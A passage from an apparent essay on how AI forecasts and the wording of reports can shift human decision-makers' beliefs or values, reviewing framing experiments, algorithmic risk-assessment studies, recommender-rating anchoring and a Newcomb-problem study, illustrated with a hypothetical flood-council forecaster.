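| Lives saved (152 students) | Saves 200 | 1/3 chance of saving 600, 2/3 chance of saving nobody | 72% |
| Deaths (155 students) | 400 die | 1/3 chance that nobody dies, 2/3 chance that 600 die | 22% |

If 200 of the 600 live, the other 400 die, so both groups faced the same choice. No student saw both versions, so none gave inconsistent answers. But if the groups were alike, a gap of 50 percentage points means at least half of the students would have chosen differently if they had read the other version. Tversky and Kahneman saw the same reversal in several other groups, including university staff and physicians.

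### Survival and mortality figures for cancer treatment

The disease problem is about how much risk to take. The flood council has to trade one kind of consequence against another, and a medical experiment comes closer to that. McNeil, Pauker and Sox (1982), working with Tversky, asked people to imagine that they had lung cancer and to choose between surgery and radiation. The participants in *On the elicitation of preferences for alternative therapies* were 238 patients with various chronic conditions, 491 graduate students and 424 physicians. Some of them read survival figures like these:

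| Out of 100 patients | Surgery | Radiation |
|---|---|---|
| Alive after the treatment | 90 | 100 |
| Alive after one year | 68 | 77 |
| Alive after five years | 34 | 22 |

Others read the same outcomes as numbers of deaths, with 10 patients dying during or soon after surgery and none dying during radiation. *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1986) reports that 18% of those who read the survival figures preferred radiation, compared with 44% of those who read the deaths. The effect was no smaller among experienced physicians or business students with statistical training than among clinic patients. Physicians know that 90% survival means 10% mortality, so poor arithmetic is an unlikely explanation.

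With surgery, ten more of every hundred patients die early, but twelve more are alive after five years. The group shown death rates seems to have given more weight to cutting early deaths from 10 to 0 than the group shown survival rates gave to raising early survival from 90 to 100. The wording appears to have changed the weight people gave to early survival, provided that both groups believed the same things about the treatments.

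### Reference points

Tversky and Kahneman explained the disease problem with prospect theory, a model of how people choose under risk. In this model, people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point. Each further gain or loss matters a little less than the one before, and losses matter more than gains of the same size. People who read "saved" take 600 deaths as the reference point and see every survivor as a gain, while people who read "die" start from no deaths and see every death as a loss.

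A calculation shows how this can reverse a choice. *A systematic review of risky-choice framing effects* (Kühberger, 2023) quotes the value function that Tversky and Kahneman estimated in 1992, in which a gain of *x* is worth x^0.88 and a loss of *x* is worth −2.25 × x^0.88. If we leave out the theory's separate adjustment for probabilities, the programmes score as follows.

| Wording | Sure programme | Risky programme |
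|---|---|---|
| Lives saved | 200^0.88 = 106 | 1/3 × 600^0.88 = 93 |
| Deaths | −2.25 × 400^0.88 = −439 | 2/3 × (−2.25 × 600^0.88) = −418 |

Saving the first 200 people is worth 38% as much as saving all 600 when the outcomes are described as lives saved, but only 30% as much when they are described as deaths. The sure programme is the better choice whenever that share is above a third, so it wins under the first wording and the risky programme wins under the second. The theory therefore describes a change in the weight people give the outcomes, while their beliefs stay the same.

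The theory also predicts that wording can change choices without risk. Suppose 12 people would drown if the flood council built nothing, and that 2 would die under plan A and 8 under plan B. The plans score 7.6 and 3.4 when described by lives saved, a gap of 4.2, and −4.1 and −14.0 when described by deaths, a gap of 9.9. Describing the outcomes as deaths would therefore make the six-life difference between the plans count more than twice as much relative to the homes, enough to move a council with a weight of 0.7 from plan B to plan A.

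Real readers may not respond so strongly. Imai, Nunnari and colleagues (2025) combined 812 estimates from 166 papers in *Meta-Analysis of Risk-Taking Propensities* and found that people, on average, become less sensitive to each further gain or loss. This supports the general shape of the curve but does not show that councillors would respond to deaths and homes in this way.

### Risky-choice, attribute and goal framing

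Levin, Schneider and Gaeth (1998), in *All Frames Are Not Created Equal*, argued that researchers were using one name for several effects. Their typology distinguishes three:

- **Risky-choice framing** describes the outcomes of a safer and a riskier option as gains or as losses, as in the disease problem.
- **Attribute framing** describes one feature of a thing in positive or negative terms. Minced beef can be 80% lean or 20% fat.
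- **Goal framing** stresses either the benefit of doing something or the cost of not doing it. A flood warning might tell residents that they will be safe if they leave, or that they may drown if they stay.

A forecaster that only reports consequences has little reason to use goal framing, which people mostly use to persuade. But it can hardly avoid attribute framing, because it has to describe a defence as either 95% reliable or 5% likely to fail.

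All three types try to keep the facts the same. Kühberger distinguishes them from emphasis framing, which emphasizes different aspects of an issue. For example, a government can present help for the poor as a humanitarian act or as public spending, but the two descriptions are not equivalent. The council's two reports, one opening with the lives and the other with the map, contain the same facts but differ in emphasis, so experiments with equivalent wordings provide only indirect evidence about the reports.

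### How large the effects are

Researchers often measure a framing effect with Cohen's *d*, the difference between the two groups' average answers divided by the typical spread of answers within a group. For problems like the disease problem, Kühberger estimates *d* at about 0.60. A large replication project also found 0.60, and a survey of more than 100,000 people in 49 countries found about the same on a similar scale. An effect of this size usually means that the percentage of people choosing a given option differs between the groups by 22 to 26 points, roughly half the difference in the original experiment.

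Effects on moral judgements are more uncertain. *Valence framing effects on moral judgments* combined 146 experiments with 49,564 participants and found an average effect of 0.50. Correcting for journals' tendency to publish positive results reduced the estimate to 0.22, whereas a similar correction left the estimate for risky choices at 0.52. The table also includes figures from Kühberger's review.

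| What researchers varied | What they measured | Average effect (*d*) |
|---|---|---|
| Gains or losses in disease-type problems | Choice between a sure and a risky option | About 0.60 |
| Positive or negative description of an act or outcome | Moral judgement | 0.50, or 0.22 after correction |
| Positive or negative description of food | Attitude to the food | 0.82 |
| Positive or negative description of food | Intention to buy or eat it | 0.05 |
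| Benefits of acting or costs of not acting | Persuasion | About 0.10 |

The food results show that a description can make people speak much more warmly of something while barely changing what they intend to do about it, so the designer of a forecaster should check how councillors vote as well as how they feel about the report.

In medicine, the systematic review *Describing treatment effects to patients* found that people were about 1.5 times as likely to prefer surgery when they read about survival instead of mortality. The better studies and those that looked at actual decisions also showed the effect, but less convincingly. Real stakes don't reliably remove framing effects. When Kühberger and colleagues paid people according to their choices between gambles, the usual effect appeared for larger sums but not for small ones.

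Differences between people explain little of the framing effect. Peters and Levin (2008), in *Dissecting the risky-choice framing effect*, found that wording had a large direct effect on people who were poor with numbers, while those who were good with numbers chose almost entirely by how attractive they had rated each option. Across the wider literature, though, Kühberger found only small effects of numeracy and no consistent link with thinking style. Having seen the problem before doesn't seem to reduce the effect either. About a quarter of the Mechanical Turk workers in *Online panels in social science research* said they already knew the disease problem, and their answers depended on the wording as much as the other workers' did.

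Framing effects tend to grow under time pressure and shrink when people are made to deliberate. In attribute framing, the description also matters less, or stops mattering, when people can try the product, but a council can't experience a flood in advance.

### Whether "200" means "at least 200"

The sentence "200 people will be saved" leaves out what happens to the other 400. A reader might take it to mean that at least 200 will live, since some of the others could survive too. The sure programme would then save more people on average than the risky one. Likewise, "400 people will die" could mean that at least 400 will, which would make the sure programme worse than the risky one. Someone who read the sentences this way could switch programmes without changing how much weight they give each outcome. The framing effect would then come from a change in beliefs, and a clearer report would remove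 it.

Researchers tested this by describing both halves of each option. In most earlier studies, the effect then disappeared. But *Risky-Choice Framing Effects Result Partly From Mismatched Option Descriptions* (DeKay and Dou, 2024) found that some of it remained. *Risky-choice framing effects persist when option descriptions are matched and complete* (DeKay, 2026) repeated the experiment with 1,697 American adults. Each participant made four choices, about a disease, a drought, an investment and a wildfire.

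With the standard wording, people took the risk in 23.8% of choices about gains and 47.5% of choices about losses. With complete descriptions, the figures were 25.0% and 34.9%. Completing the descriptions therefore reduced the gap between gains and losses by more than half, to about ten percentage points. Most of the earlier studies had fewer than 100 participants reading complete descriptions, too few to detect an effect of that size reliably.

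DeKay suggests that the remaining effect comes from negative phrases. "400 people will not be saved" may sound less terrible than "no people will be saved", and "200 people will not die" less wonderful than "nobody will die". A model that treated such phrases as milder fit the results, including those from 2024, though DeKay had not registered the model in advance. If the explanation is right, people who understand the numbers correctly still respond to how strongly the sentences express them.

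The experiment also varied which half of each option's description people read, and this had a larger effect than the choice between "saved" and "die". When participants read how many people the sure option would save, but only the chance that the risky option would save no one, they took the risk in 11.3% of choices. When they read how many the sure option would not save, but only the chance that the risky option would save everyone, they took it in 62.0%. Both versions described outcomes in terms of saving, and every statement was true. Readers had to guess the missing half, so some of this difference probably came from their beliefs. The practical lesson for forecasters is to check for omissions before considering word choice.

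### What a choice of words tells the reader

Even when people have complete numbers, the wording can still change their beliefs, because people choose their words for reasons and the choice carries hints. *Do People Explicitly Make a Frame Choice Based on the Reference Point?* (Honda, Shirasuna and colleagues, 2018) describes a half-litre glass holding a quarter of a litre. People tend to call it half full if it started empty, and half empty if it started full.

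A listener can infer what a speaker thinks from how the speaker words a fact. Sher and McKenzie, whose account Kühberger reviews, call this information leakage. An adviser who writes about the 200 people a programme will save may be hinting that 200 is more than anyone expected, or that she favours the programme. *The Framing Preference for Large and Increasing Components* makes the same point about a course with a 60% success rate and a 40% failure rate. The two rates are logically equivalent, but a listener can learn different things from hearing one or the other. Using such a hint is reasonable when the speaker knows more than the listener.

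Leakage can't explain every effect of this kind, because animals show similar ones without language. In a study that Kühberger describes, starlings learned to expect either one food pellet or seven. They then chose between four pellets for certain and an equal chance of two or six. The birds that expected seven, for which four was a loss, chose the gamble more often, as people do when they read about outcomes in terms of deaths. This supports the idea of reference points, but the study changed the birds' experience rather than the wording of a description, so it is weaker evidence about how people read reports.

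The hint can mislead readers when the writer is a machine. Suppose a forecaster writes "saves 10 people" only because its template always counts survivors. A councillor who infers that ten is unusually good would be misled, even though the sentence is true. Leakage can therefore do harm even when it changes only beliefs. Sher and McKenzie point out that two descriptions give the same evidence only if the speaker chooses between them disinterestedly, for example at random. A forecaster could choose at random and tell its readers so, but they might still not ignore the hint.

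### Preferences built from the first reasons that come to mind

Query theory holds that people construct their preferences, whereas the reference-point and leakage accounts both allow that people already have settled values. In query theory, people ask themselves a series of questions, such as what favors the sure option and what favors the risky one, and answer them from memory. The questions that come first tend to yield more reasons, so a frame works by changing the order of the questions.

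In *Risky choice frames shift the structure and emotional valence of internal arguments*, Wall, Crookes and colleagues (2020) tested this on the disease problem by having people list their arguments. Those who read about lives saved listed arguments for the sure option earlier and more often than those who read about deaths. When the researchers steered which arguments people gave first, the framing effect shrank.

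*A meta-analysis of query theory, a psychological process account of framing effects* (Composto, Duncan and colleagues, 2025) combined 27 papers on several kinds of choice. Framing changed the order of people's reasons (*d* = 0.34), and the order and content of those reasons explained part of framing's effect on choice. When experimenters changed the order directly, the framing effect fell from 0.92 to 0.39.

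These results support the idea that people construct at least some preferences as they read. But a substantial effect remained after researchers changed the order, so query theory doesn't fully explain framing.

### Whether anything lasting changes

Framing experiments rarely track people beyond one session, but work on constructed preferences gives some reason to think that an arbitrary starting point can have longer-lasting effects. In *Coherent Arbitrariness*, Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2003) asked students whether they would pay a price equal to the last two digits of their social security number for goods such as wine and a computer keyboard, and then asked for the most they would pay. Students with higher digits named much higher prices, although the digits were obviously not evidence of what the goods were worth.

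Yet the students' answers were sensible relative to each other, since they offered more for the better wine than for the ordinary one. In further experiments, the researchers paid people to listen to an unpleasant noise. Participants asked for more money to hear it for longer, but those who had started by considering a high price asked for more than the others throughout the session. Economists who later repeated experiments of this kind often found much weaker effects, so the size of the original effect is doubtful.

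The pattern still matters for the flood council. Its members might require the same number of extra lives saved for each additional street demolished, whichever plan they are judging. That consistency would not show that they held this rate before they read the report.

Studies of choice blindness followed people for longer. In these studies, researchers secretly change a person's answer and then ask about it as if it were the person's own. Strandberg and colleagues (2018) reversed some of the answers that 140 people gave to questions about political issues. Participants corrected only about half of the changes. A week later, their attitudes had moved towards the altered answers, and considerably further if the researchers had also asked them for supporting arguments. A second experiment with 232 people had the same result.

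This is better evidence of lasting change than any of the wording experiments, but the method involves deceiving people about what they said. An honest forecaster would not do that on purpose, but it might do it by accident. If a system summarises a council's stated priorities wrongly and reads the summary back before the next decision, the councillors may accept the mistake and begin to defend it.

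Wording can affect what people experience a few days later. *Can Positive Framing Reduce Nocebo Side Effects?* reviews an influenza vaccine study in which patients read either that 60% of people would not get a sore arm or that 40% would. Three days later, patients who had read the positive version reported fewer side effects and had missed less work. Their values need not have changed. This is a case of performative prediction in which the wording of the forecast, rather than the number, changed the outcome.

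### Remedies tested on people

The obvious remedy is to show both frames. In an experiment that Kühberger cites, James Druckman told participants that the sure programme would save 200 people and that 400 would die, and the framing effect disappeared. In a sense it had to, because there were no longer two groups reading different wordings. What matters then is how the combined report affects its readers' judgments.

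The medical evidence on how people respond to seeing both frames is inconsistent. Mazur and Hickam (1990), in *Treatment Preferences of Patients and Physicians*, gave patients both survival and mortality figures from the lung cancer problem, and the patients chose as if they had seen only mortality. In *Differences in Simulated Doctor and Patient Medical Decision Making*, people who saw both chose surgery about as readily as people who saw only survival. The review *Communicating treatment risks and benefits to cancer patients* includes an experiment in which the mixed version also had a similar effect to the positive one. Reporting both figures therefore treats all readers alike, but it may not leave them halfway between the two frames.

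Showing the same result in several forms may help people understand the figures. *Risk framing alters perception of benefit* (2011), in the medical newsletter I.M. Matters, reported on a survey of Geneva's doctors and of recently hospitalised patients. They judged a new drug in an invented trial, where 96% of patients survived with the new drug and 94% with the old one. Framing biased doctors and patients to a similar degree. Respondents interpreted the trial most accurately when they saw survival, mortality and the relative reduction in deaths together.

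Showing people both frames, one after the other, does not necessarily eliminate the framing effect. *(Almost) No Evidence of Self–Other Differences in Risk Preferences and Cognitive Processing* (Mayiwar, 2025) reports four experiments with 1,337 Norwegian financial advisers, managers and other employees. Each person answered the same problem in both frames, in random order. They were still more willing to take risks when they read about losses, by 0.3 to 0.4 points on a nine-point scale. That is less than a fifth of the typical spread in their answers, and on average they leaned toward the safe option in both frames. Seeing both frames may have made the effect smaller than in the classic experiments, but the participants and problems also differed. Deciding for a client or colleague did not reduce the effect, which suggests that public duty may not protect a council from it.

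Asking for reasons works better when it changes which reasons people consider first. But the choice-blindness results suggest that councillors who have to justify a weight they picked up from the report's layout may hold on to it for longer. It would be safer to collect their reasons before they read the report, or to have them argue for each plan in turn before they state a preference.

Exposure to competing frames can also weaken framing effects. In a 2004 study, Druckman showed some participants the opposite frame as well, and had others discuss the problem with people who had read that frame. Both methods often weakened the framing effect and sometimes eliminated it. A council could give half its members the report that opens with lives and the other half the report that opens with the map, then have them talk before the vote. The method depends on real discussion, because if the members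 just vote by email, the effects of the two frames may or may not cancel out.

Changing the number format had little effect in the one available comparison, in which *Replication Rate, Framing, and Format Affect Attitudes and Decisions about Science Claims* expressed a replication rate as "4 of 10" instead of as a percentage. With a positive frame, 82% of participants favoured one of two drugs, and with a negative frame, 36% did.

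### What a forecaster's designer could do

The easiest improvement is to make the forecaster state both the good and bad parts of every outcome for every option. For plan A, it would say that 10 people live and 2 still drown, and it would do the same for plan B. Where a plan is risky, it would give the chances of both success and failure. Readers would then not have to guess what was left out. This also adds little length and sacrifices little accuracy, unlike searching for perfectly neutral wording, which may not exist.

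The designer should also state the baseline. "Saves 10 people" compares plan A with building nothing, and "2 people die" compares it with a flood that harms nobody. A report can include both comparisons and let the council decide which one matters. If there is still more than one way to word the forecast, the forecaster can choose the wording at random for each reader.

Designers still need to test finished reports on people, even if they take all these measures. The test has to be large because the effects that remain after a careful rewrite are small. A designer would need roughly 330 readers for each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a shift from 25% to 35%, like the one DeKay found with complete descriptions. No council has that many members, but a company that supplies a thousand councils could recruit enough readers. It should check their beliefs as well as their votes, and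 test some of them again later.

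## Experiments in which people see an algorithm's forecast

In a framing experiment, everyone gets the same facts in different words. An algorithm's forecast usually adds facts, so people who read one should sometimes judge differently from people who don't. To detect a change in weights, an experimenter therefore has to compare decisions that rest on the same beliefs.

*Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts* (Green and Chen, 2021) reports an experiment designed to make this comparison. The experiment tests the split between prediction and evaluation more directly than the framing studies do.

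### Separating the estimate of risk from the decision

Green and Chen studied risk assessments, which are programs that estimate how likely someone is to cause a particular bad outcome. Many American courts use them when deciding whether to release a defendant before trial. Supporters say the score improves the judge's estimate of the risk and leaves the decision to the judge. The split rests on the same assumption.

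Green and Chen divide such a decision into two stages. In the risk-prediction process, the decision maker uses facts about the defendant to estimate the chance of a missed trial or another arrest. In the decision-making process, the decision maker weighs this perceived risk against other concerns, such as the defendant's liberty and the hardship that jail would cause the family. The first stage produces the probabilities p, and the second applies the values u. If decision makers who perceive the same risk decide differently after seeing the score, the score has affected more than their estimate of risk.

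Earlier experiments could not show whether a forecast changed people's beliefs or the weight they gave to different considerations. In one that Green and Chen describe, 340 judges sentenced imaginary defendants. Seeing a risk assessment made them more likely to imprison a poor defendant and less likely to imprison a well-off one. Either change could explain this result.

Green and Chen's 2,140 participants were American laypeople recruited through Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. About half considered whether to detain defendants before trial. The rest considered government loans for home improvements, where an official has to balance the risk of default against the aim of helping low-income people who can't get an affordable bank loan.

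Within each setting, the researchers showed the risk assessment's score to half the participants. Separately, they asked a quarter of the participants to estimate risks and three quarters to make decisions. Each person estimating risks gave a percentage for 40 defendants or applicants, and each person making decisions said yes or no to 30, drawn from the same 300 real cases. The scores came from models that Green and Chen had trained on past cases, and appeared as percentages in steps of ten, without advice about what to decide.

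For each case, the researchers averaged the estimates of the prediction group that had seen the score and treated the result as the perceived risk of the decision makers who had also seen it. They did the same for the groups that had not seen it. Asking each participant for both an estimate and a decision would have been simpler, but a question about risk would have made everybody think about risk, including the people who saw no score, and this could have hidden the effect the researchers were looking for.

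### Results for defendants and loan applicants

In the prediction groups, the scores improved people's estimates, as supporters of such scores expect. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the quality of the estimates rose from 0.72 to 0.75 for defendants and from 0.75 to 0.83 for loan applicants. Average perceived risk fell slightly for defendants, from 40.6% to 38.9%, and much more for loan applicants, from 38.5% to 24.3%.

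Participants who saw the scores turned down 23.1% of loans, compared with 22.1% among those who saw no scores, a difference small enough to be chance. If only their beliefs had changed, they should have turned down far fewer loans than the other group.

Green and Chen then fitted curves that give the chance of detention or rejection at each level of perceived risk. If the scores had affected only people's estimates of risk, the curves would have been the same whether or not people saw the scores.

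| Perceived risk | Detained, no score | Detained, with score | Loan rejected, no score | Loan rejected, with score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10.6% | 4.7% | 2.8% | 6.0% |
| 30% | 28.1% | 21.8% | 8.7% | 18.8% |
| 50% | 56.4% | 61.1% | 23.9% | 45.8% |
| 70% | 81.0% | 89.8% | 50.8% | 75.3% |

In the pretrial setting, the curve was steeper when participants saw the score. Each extra 10 points of perceived risk multiplied the odds of detention by 2.39 with the score, compared with 1.82 without it. The two curves cross at a perceived risk of about 42%, so participants who saw scores were more lenient towards defendants below that level and harsher towards those above it.

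In the loans setting, the whole curve rose. The fitted model gives the log-odds of rejection, and its coefficients show how the figures for an applicant with a perceived risk of 30% arise (the model counts risk in tens, so 30% is 3):

without the score: −4.15 + 0.60 × 3 = −2.35, or an 8.7% chance of rejection

with the score: −4.15 + 0.74 + 0.65 × 3 = −1.46, or an 18.8% chance of rejection

Most of the difference comes from the 0.74, which applies at every level of risk. Without the score, the perceived risk would have to be about 45% to produce an 18.8% chance of rejection, so participants who saw the scores treated a 30% risk roughly as the others treated a 45% risk.

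The same model shows how a large change in beliefs could leave the number of rejections almost unchanged. At the average perceived risk without the score, 38.5%, it gives a 14% chance of rejection. If the score had only lowered perceived risk to 24.3%, the chance would have fallen to 6%. With the change in the curve as well, it is back at 14%. (These figures are lower than the overall rejection rates because they describe a typical applicant and a typical participant, and both varied a lot.)

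Green and Chen ran simulations on more than 4,000 further cases in each setting to estimate the effect of the changes in the curves alone. For loans, the rejection rate would have dropped from 22.2% to 14.9% if the scores had improved people's estimates without changing the curve, but the change in the curve brought it to 23.2%. For defendants, the steeper curve reduced detention by 4.9 percentage points for white defendants and by 3.0 for Black defendants, who had higher perceived risks on average. The gap in detention rates between the two groups grew from 5.6 to 7.5 points.

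The pretrial change widened the racial gap, but fewer people of both races went to jail, and the decisions matched defendants' later conduct slightly better. Whether the change was for the worse depends on what one values, but under the split, the forecaster has no authority to choose those values for the court.

The participants seemed not to notice that their decisions had become more attentive to risk. Those who had seen scores and made decisions expressed less support for basing decisions on risk than those who had not. Green and Chen also asked them to divide 100 points among the considerations an official should weigh. In the loans setting, people gave the likelihood of repayment 41 points without the score and 39 with it, not a reliable difference. A council that wanted to check whether a forecast had changed how its members weighed such considerations could therefore learn little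 by asking them what they cared about.

### Whether the participants' weights really changed

The fitted curves can be used to estimate roughly how bad participants considered one kind of mistake relative to the other. If a participant is undecided about a loan when the risk of default is p, refusing somebody who would have repaid must seem p/(1 − p) times as bad to them as lending to somebody who defaults. Without the score, participants rejected half of applicants at a perceived risk of 69%, which makes a wrongful refusal about 2.2 times as bad as a default. With the score, they rejected half at about 52%, which makes a wrongful refusal only 1.1 times as bad. Few applicants had perceived risks that high, so the ratios are extrapolations, but they suggest a large shift against lending.

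The same calculation gives a different result for defendants. The halfway point was 46% without the score and 45% with it, so the typical trade-off between liberty and safety hardly changed. But decisions followed perceived risk more closely when people saw the score. People may have given risk more weight relative to everything else they noticed about a defendant, which would be a weight change, or they may just have decided less erratically.

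The way the experiment measured beliefs adds to the doubt about the pretrial result. Each perceived risk is the average of about 18 people's estimates, with a typical error of about 5 points, and a decision maker's own estimate may have differed from it. Such errors tend to flatten a curve. If seeing a score made people's estimates more alike, the average would be closer to each decision maker's own estimate, and the curve could steepen even if nobody's weights had changed. This would not explain the loan result, where the slope barely changed and the whole curve rose.

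A different problem could affect the loan results. The people who estimated risks could earn up to a dollar extra for accuracy, whereas the decision makers had no such bonus and may have given the scores less attention. Green and Chen accept that the scores might have affected decision makers' beliefs less, but think it implausible that the scores pushed those beliefs in the opposite direction. They point out that when participants saw the score, almost half of the applicants whose perceived risk fell became more likely to be rejected.

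That figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because random variation would also have produced about as many rises as falls if decision makers had ignored the scores. Another of their results is a better reply. The further an applicant's perceived risk fell, the better that applicant did relative to others, so decision makers were using the scores at least to some extent. If the scores had changed only their beliefs, total rejections should have fallen, but they did not.

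Participants may instead have compared applicants with one another and turned down roughly the riskiest fifth, whatever the percentages were. In that case, they had no fixed trade-off between defaults and aid for the scores to disturb, and would have been forming a preference from the range of numbers they saw. This is hardly more reassuring for the split, since the forecast would still have helped to determine the standard by which people judged it.

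Green and Chen also consider whether the scores just made people more confident in their estimates of risk. Someone who trusts an estimate more might reasonably rely on it more, and this would be a change in belief. They argue that confidence should make people more lenient at low risks and harsher at high ones. This happened with defendants, but rejections of loan applicants rose at every level of risk. Even when participants thought an applicant had no chance of defaulting, the chance of rejection doubled from 1.6% to 3.2%, which greater confidence in that estimate is unlikely to explain. Participants who saw scores also did not report feeling more confident.

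They add that even if confidence does explain the pretrial result, the effect is the same, because risk still counts for more in the decision. That may be true for a defendant, but the two explanations call for different remedies. If people are too confident in a score, its makers can state how often it is wrong, but that won't help if people have come to care more about risk.

Participants might also infer from the presence of a score that a government which pays for a default calculator wants its officials to worry about defaults. This inference would change their beliefs about the job, much like the inferences people draw from a speaker's choice of words. Answers to the 100-point question are evidence against this explanation, because participants who saw the scores did not think that officials should give repayment any more priority.

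All the participants were laypeople making hypothetical choices, and judges in real courts may react differently, partly because some of them resent the programs. Green and Chen cite evidence that judges and financial professionals are open to similar biases, but they describe their own study as a first step towards testing experts. They ran one part of the study twice, with 240 people in December 2019 and another 250 in May 2020, and both groups assessed the same 100 defendants. The average detention rates for each defendant were almost identical in the two trials (a correlation of 0.97), and the score's influence on decisions did not detectably change. This makes a fluke unlikely, although a flaw in the method would have affected both trials.

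On balance, the loan experiment gives good evidence of a weight change, and the pretrial experiment gives weaker evidence. Neither can show a lasting value change, because participants finished in about 19 minutes and the researchers did not test whether participants would judge the next applicant differently without a score.

### Predictions of transplant success

A forecast can also change how much people care about facts that aren't in it. Narayanan, Yu and colleagues (2022), in *How Does Predictive Information Affect Human Ethical Preferences?*, asked people which of two patients should receive the only available kidney. Everyone saw how long each patient had waited, how severe their disease was, and whether they had once donated a kidney. Some participants also saw each patient's predicted chance of surviving five years after the transplant.

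Participants weighed the other facts about two patients differently when they saw identical survival predictions for both than when they saw no predictions. The researchers had expected identical predictions to make no difference. When the predictions differed, they strengthened a participant's existing preference if they favoured the same patient and weakened it if they favoured the other.

The result for identical figures may involve a belief change as well as a weight change, even though the prediction gave no reason to favour either patient. Someone who sees that one patient has kidney failure and the other is a stage less ill might assume that the sicker one is less likely to survive. Two equal survival figures correct that assumption, and the severity of the disease then matters only as a measure of need. That would be the kind of belief change a good forecast is supposed to cause.

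This explanation works less well for waiting time and past donation, which matter mainly for reasons of fairness and reciprocity. If participants gave those facts less weight because a survival figure had drawn their attention to medical benefit, their values in that judgement had shifted. Unlike Green and Chen's design, this one doesn't measure what people believed about survival without a prediction, so it can't separate belief change from weight change. The safest classification is a mixture of the two in unknown proportions.

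In a second experiment, the researchers varied the supposed source of the prediction. Participants relied more on predictions attributed to an AI system than on those attributed to a doctor, and they gave the other facts less weight when the prediction came from the AI. The researchers suggest that people may have taken the AI's figure as a summary of everything else on the page. That is partly right for a survival estimate based on disease stage, but no survival estimate can summarise what a hospital owes to someone who once donated a kidney, so a reader who treats it as a summary of the whole case is substituting a prediction for part of a value judgement.

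The difference between the two sources was much larger among workers under 40 than among older ones, though this came from an exploratory analysis. People also seldom have firm views about kidney dilemmas. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025), which tests language models on similar choices, notes that disagreement and hesitation are common even in tightly controlled experiments. If a participant had not already decided how much waiting time should matter, the prediction may have helped them decide.

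### Predicted ratings that pull people's own ratings

Some systems forecast the judgement itself, as in the example of residents' approval for plan A. A film site that shows "we think you'll give this four stars" predicts the valuer's rating of the outcome, so it forecasts u instead of p.

Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues (2013), in *Do recommender systems manipulate consumer preferences?*, tested whether seeing a predicted rating changes the rating a person gives. In two of their three laboratory experiments, people watched television programmes and rated them immediately afterwards, having seen a rating that supposedly came from a recommender system. Their own ratings moved towards it. The change was roughly proportional to how far the researchers had shifted the displayed rating, and it depended on how reliable people thought the system was. Bockstedt said in Emory Business' *Online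 ratings systems shouldn't just be a numbers game* that the effect appears even when the predictions are random.

The viewers had just watched the programme, so they hardly needed a prediction to tell them what it was like. In this respect the result is more troubling than one about films people haven't seen, where a recommendation can properly change what someone expects. *You Know What You Will Like* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) describes a field experiment in which recommendations changed people's beliefs about unseen films and, through those beliefs, what they watched.

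*Reducing Recommender System Biases* (2019), a later study by Adomavicius's group, measured how much seeing a prediction shifts people's own ratings and tried to reduce that shift by changing the display. People rated jokes after seeing predictions from a working recommender, some of which the researchers had secretly raised or lowered by one star. Raised and lowered predictions therefore differed by two stars, relative to the system's real predictions. The table gives the resulting gap in people's ratings, after adjusting for how much the system expected them to like each joke.

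| How the prediction appeared | Gap between ratings after raised and lowered predictions (stars) |
|---|---|
| Exact number | 0.80 |
| Vague number | 0.77 |
| Stars only | 0.67 |
| Stars with a number | 0.60 |
| Exact graphic | 0.49 |
| Vague graphic | 0.48 |
| Two-way verdict | 0.45 |

When the forecasts shown to people differed by two stars, their own ratings differed by about 40% of that gap if they saw an exact number and about 22% if they saw a two-way verdict. No display eliminated the effect. Showing a graphic instead of a number reduced it, but making the prediction vaguer did not reduce it alone.

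A second experiment, which varied how people gave their own ratings as well as how they saw the prediction, only partly confirmed this. The gap was 0.79 stars when both were numbers and 0.70 when both were graphics. When people saw one format and answered in the other, it was 0.55 or 0.49. For these predictions, graphics did not reliably reduce the gap, but a mismatch between display and answer formats did. The pull therefore seems to arise partly when people turn a feeling into an answer with a ready-made one in view.

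This effect is hard to classify because the prediction may change only the number people write down, not how much they like the joke. People may also treat the prediction as evidence about their own taste and so change a belief about themselves. The role of perceived reliability suggests that some do. Neither is clearly a change in u, which describes how people weigh one consequence against another, but when a rating settles a choice, the effect is the same. People also gave their ratings right after the experience, so the ratings are not evidence of lasting value change.

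A forecaster could distort the flood council's judgment by showing the score it expected councillors to give each plan. Suppose councillors who saw no predicted scores would rate two plans 0.3 stars apart, and the forecaster wrongly predicted a two-star gap the other way. If predicted scores affected ratings of plans as they affect ratings of jokes, a pull of even 0.45 stars toward the prediction would reverse the ranking. The simplest protection is to leave out predicted scores. The council needs to know how each plan would affect deaths and homes, but councillors can form their own opinions of those effects without a forecast.

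*De-biasing user preference ratings in recommender systems*, by the same group, describes an algorithm that corrects ratings after people submit them. This could stop a recommender from learning its own mistakes, but it suits a council badly, because someone would have to change the councillors' votes to match a program's estimate of what they really wanted.

### A predictor that seems to know the choice already

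People may respond to a prediction about themselves even when they don't know what it is. In *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider*, Naito and Shirado (2026) tested this with a version of Newcomb's problem, a puzzle about choice that philosophers have debated since 1969. Participants could take two boxes, A and B, or only box B. Box A held $1, and box B held either $3 or nothing.

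The researchers falsely told participants that an AI system had already predicted whether they would take only box B or both boxes. They said box B held $3 if the system had predicted that the participant would take only that box, and was empty if it had predicted that the participant would take both. The contents were fixed, so taking both boxes would pay $1 more than taking only box B, whatever box B held.

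In the first of four studies, 41% of participants gave up the certain dollar when they thought an AI had made a prediction, compared with 26% when a random wheel had filled the box. In the second, 45% gave it up when the predictor was simply labeled an AI and 42% did so after a short chat with a language model, compared with 15% in the random conditions. Across the two studies, belief in an AI predictor multiplied the odds of giving up the dollar by 3.39 (95% confidence interval 2.45 to 4.70).

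This is a large effect on choice, but it isn't a value change, since everyone presumably preferred more money to less in every condition. The difference was in how they connected their choice to the contents of the box. Someone who thinks the AI can foresee their behaviour may regard taking only box B as a sign that it holds $3. In the notation of the split, they have changed p(o|a), the probability of each outcome given each action, but not u(o). Participants' explanations fit this reading. Those who took only box B often mentioned the prediction, and participants rarely said they chose an option because they preferred it.

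The arithmetic shows how much depends on belief. Let q be the probability that the AI predicts correctly, whichever choice the person makes. Someone who treats their choice as evidence of the prediction expects

3q dollars from taking only box B

q + 4(1 − q) = 4 − 3q dollars from taking both boxes

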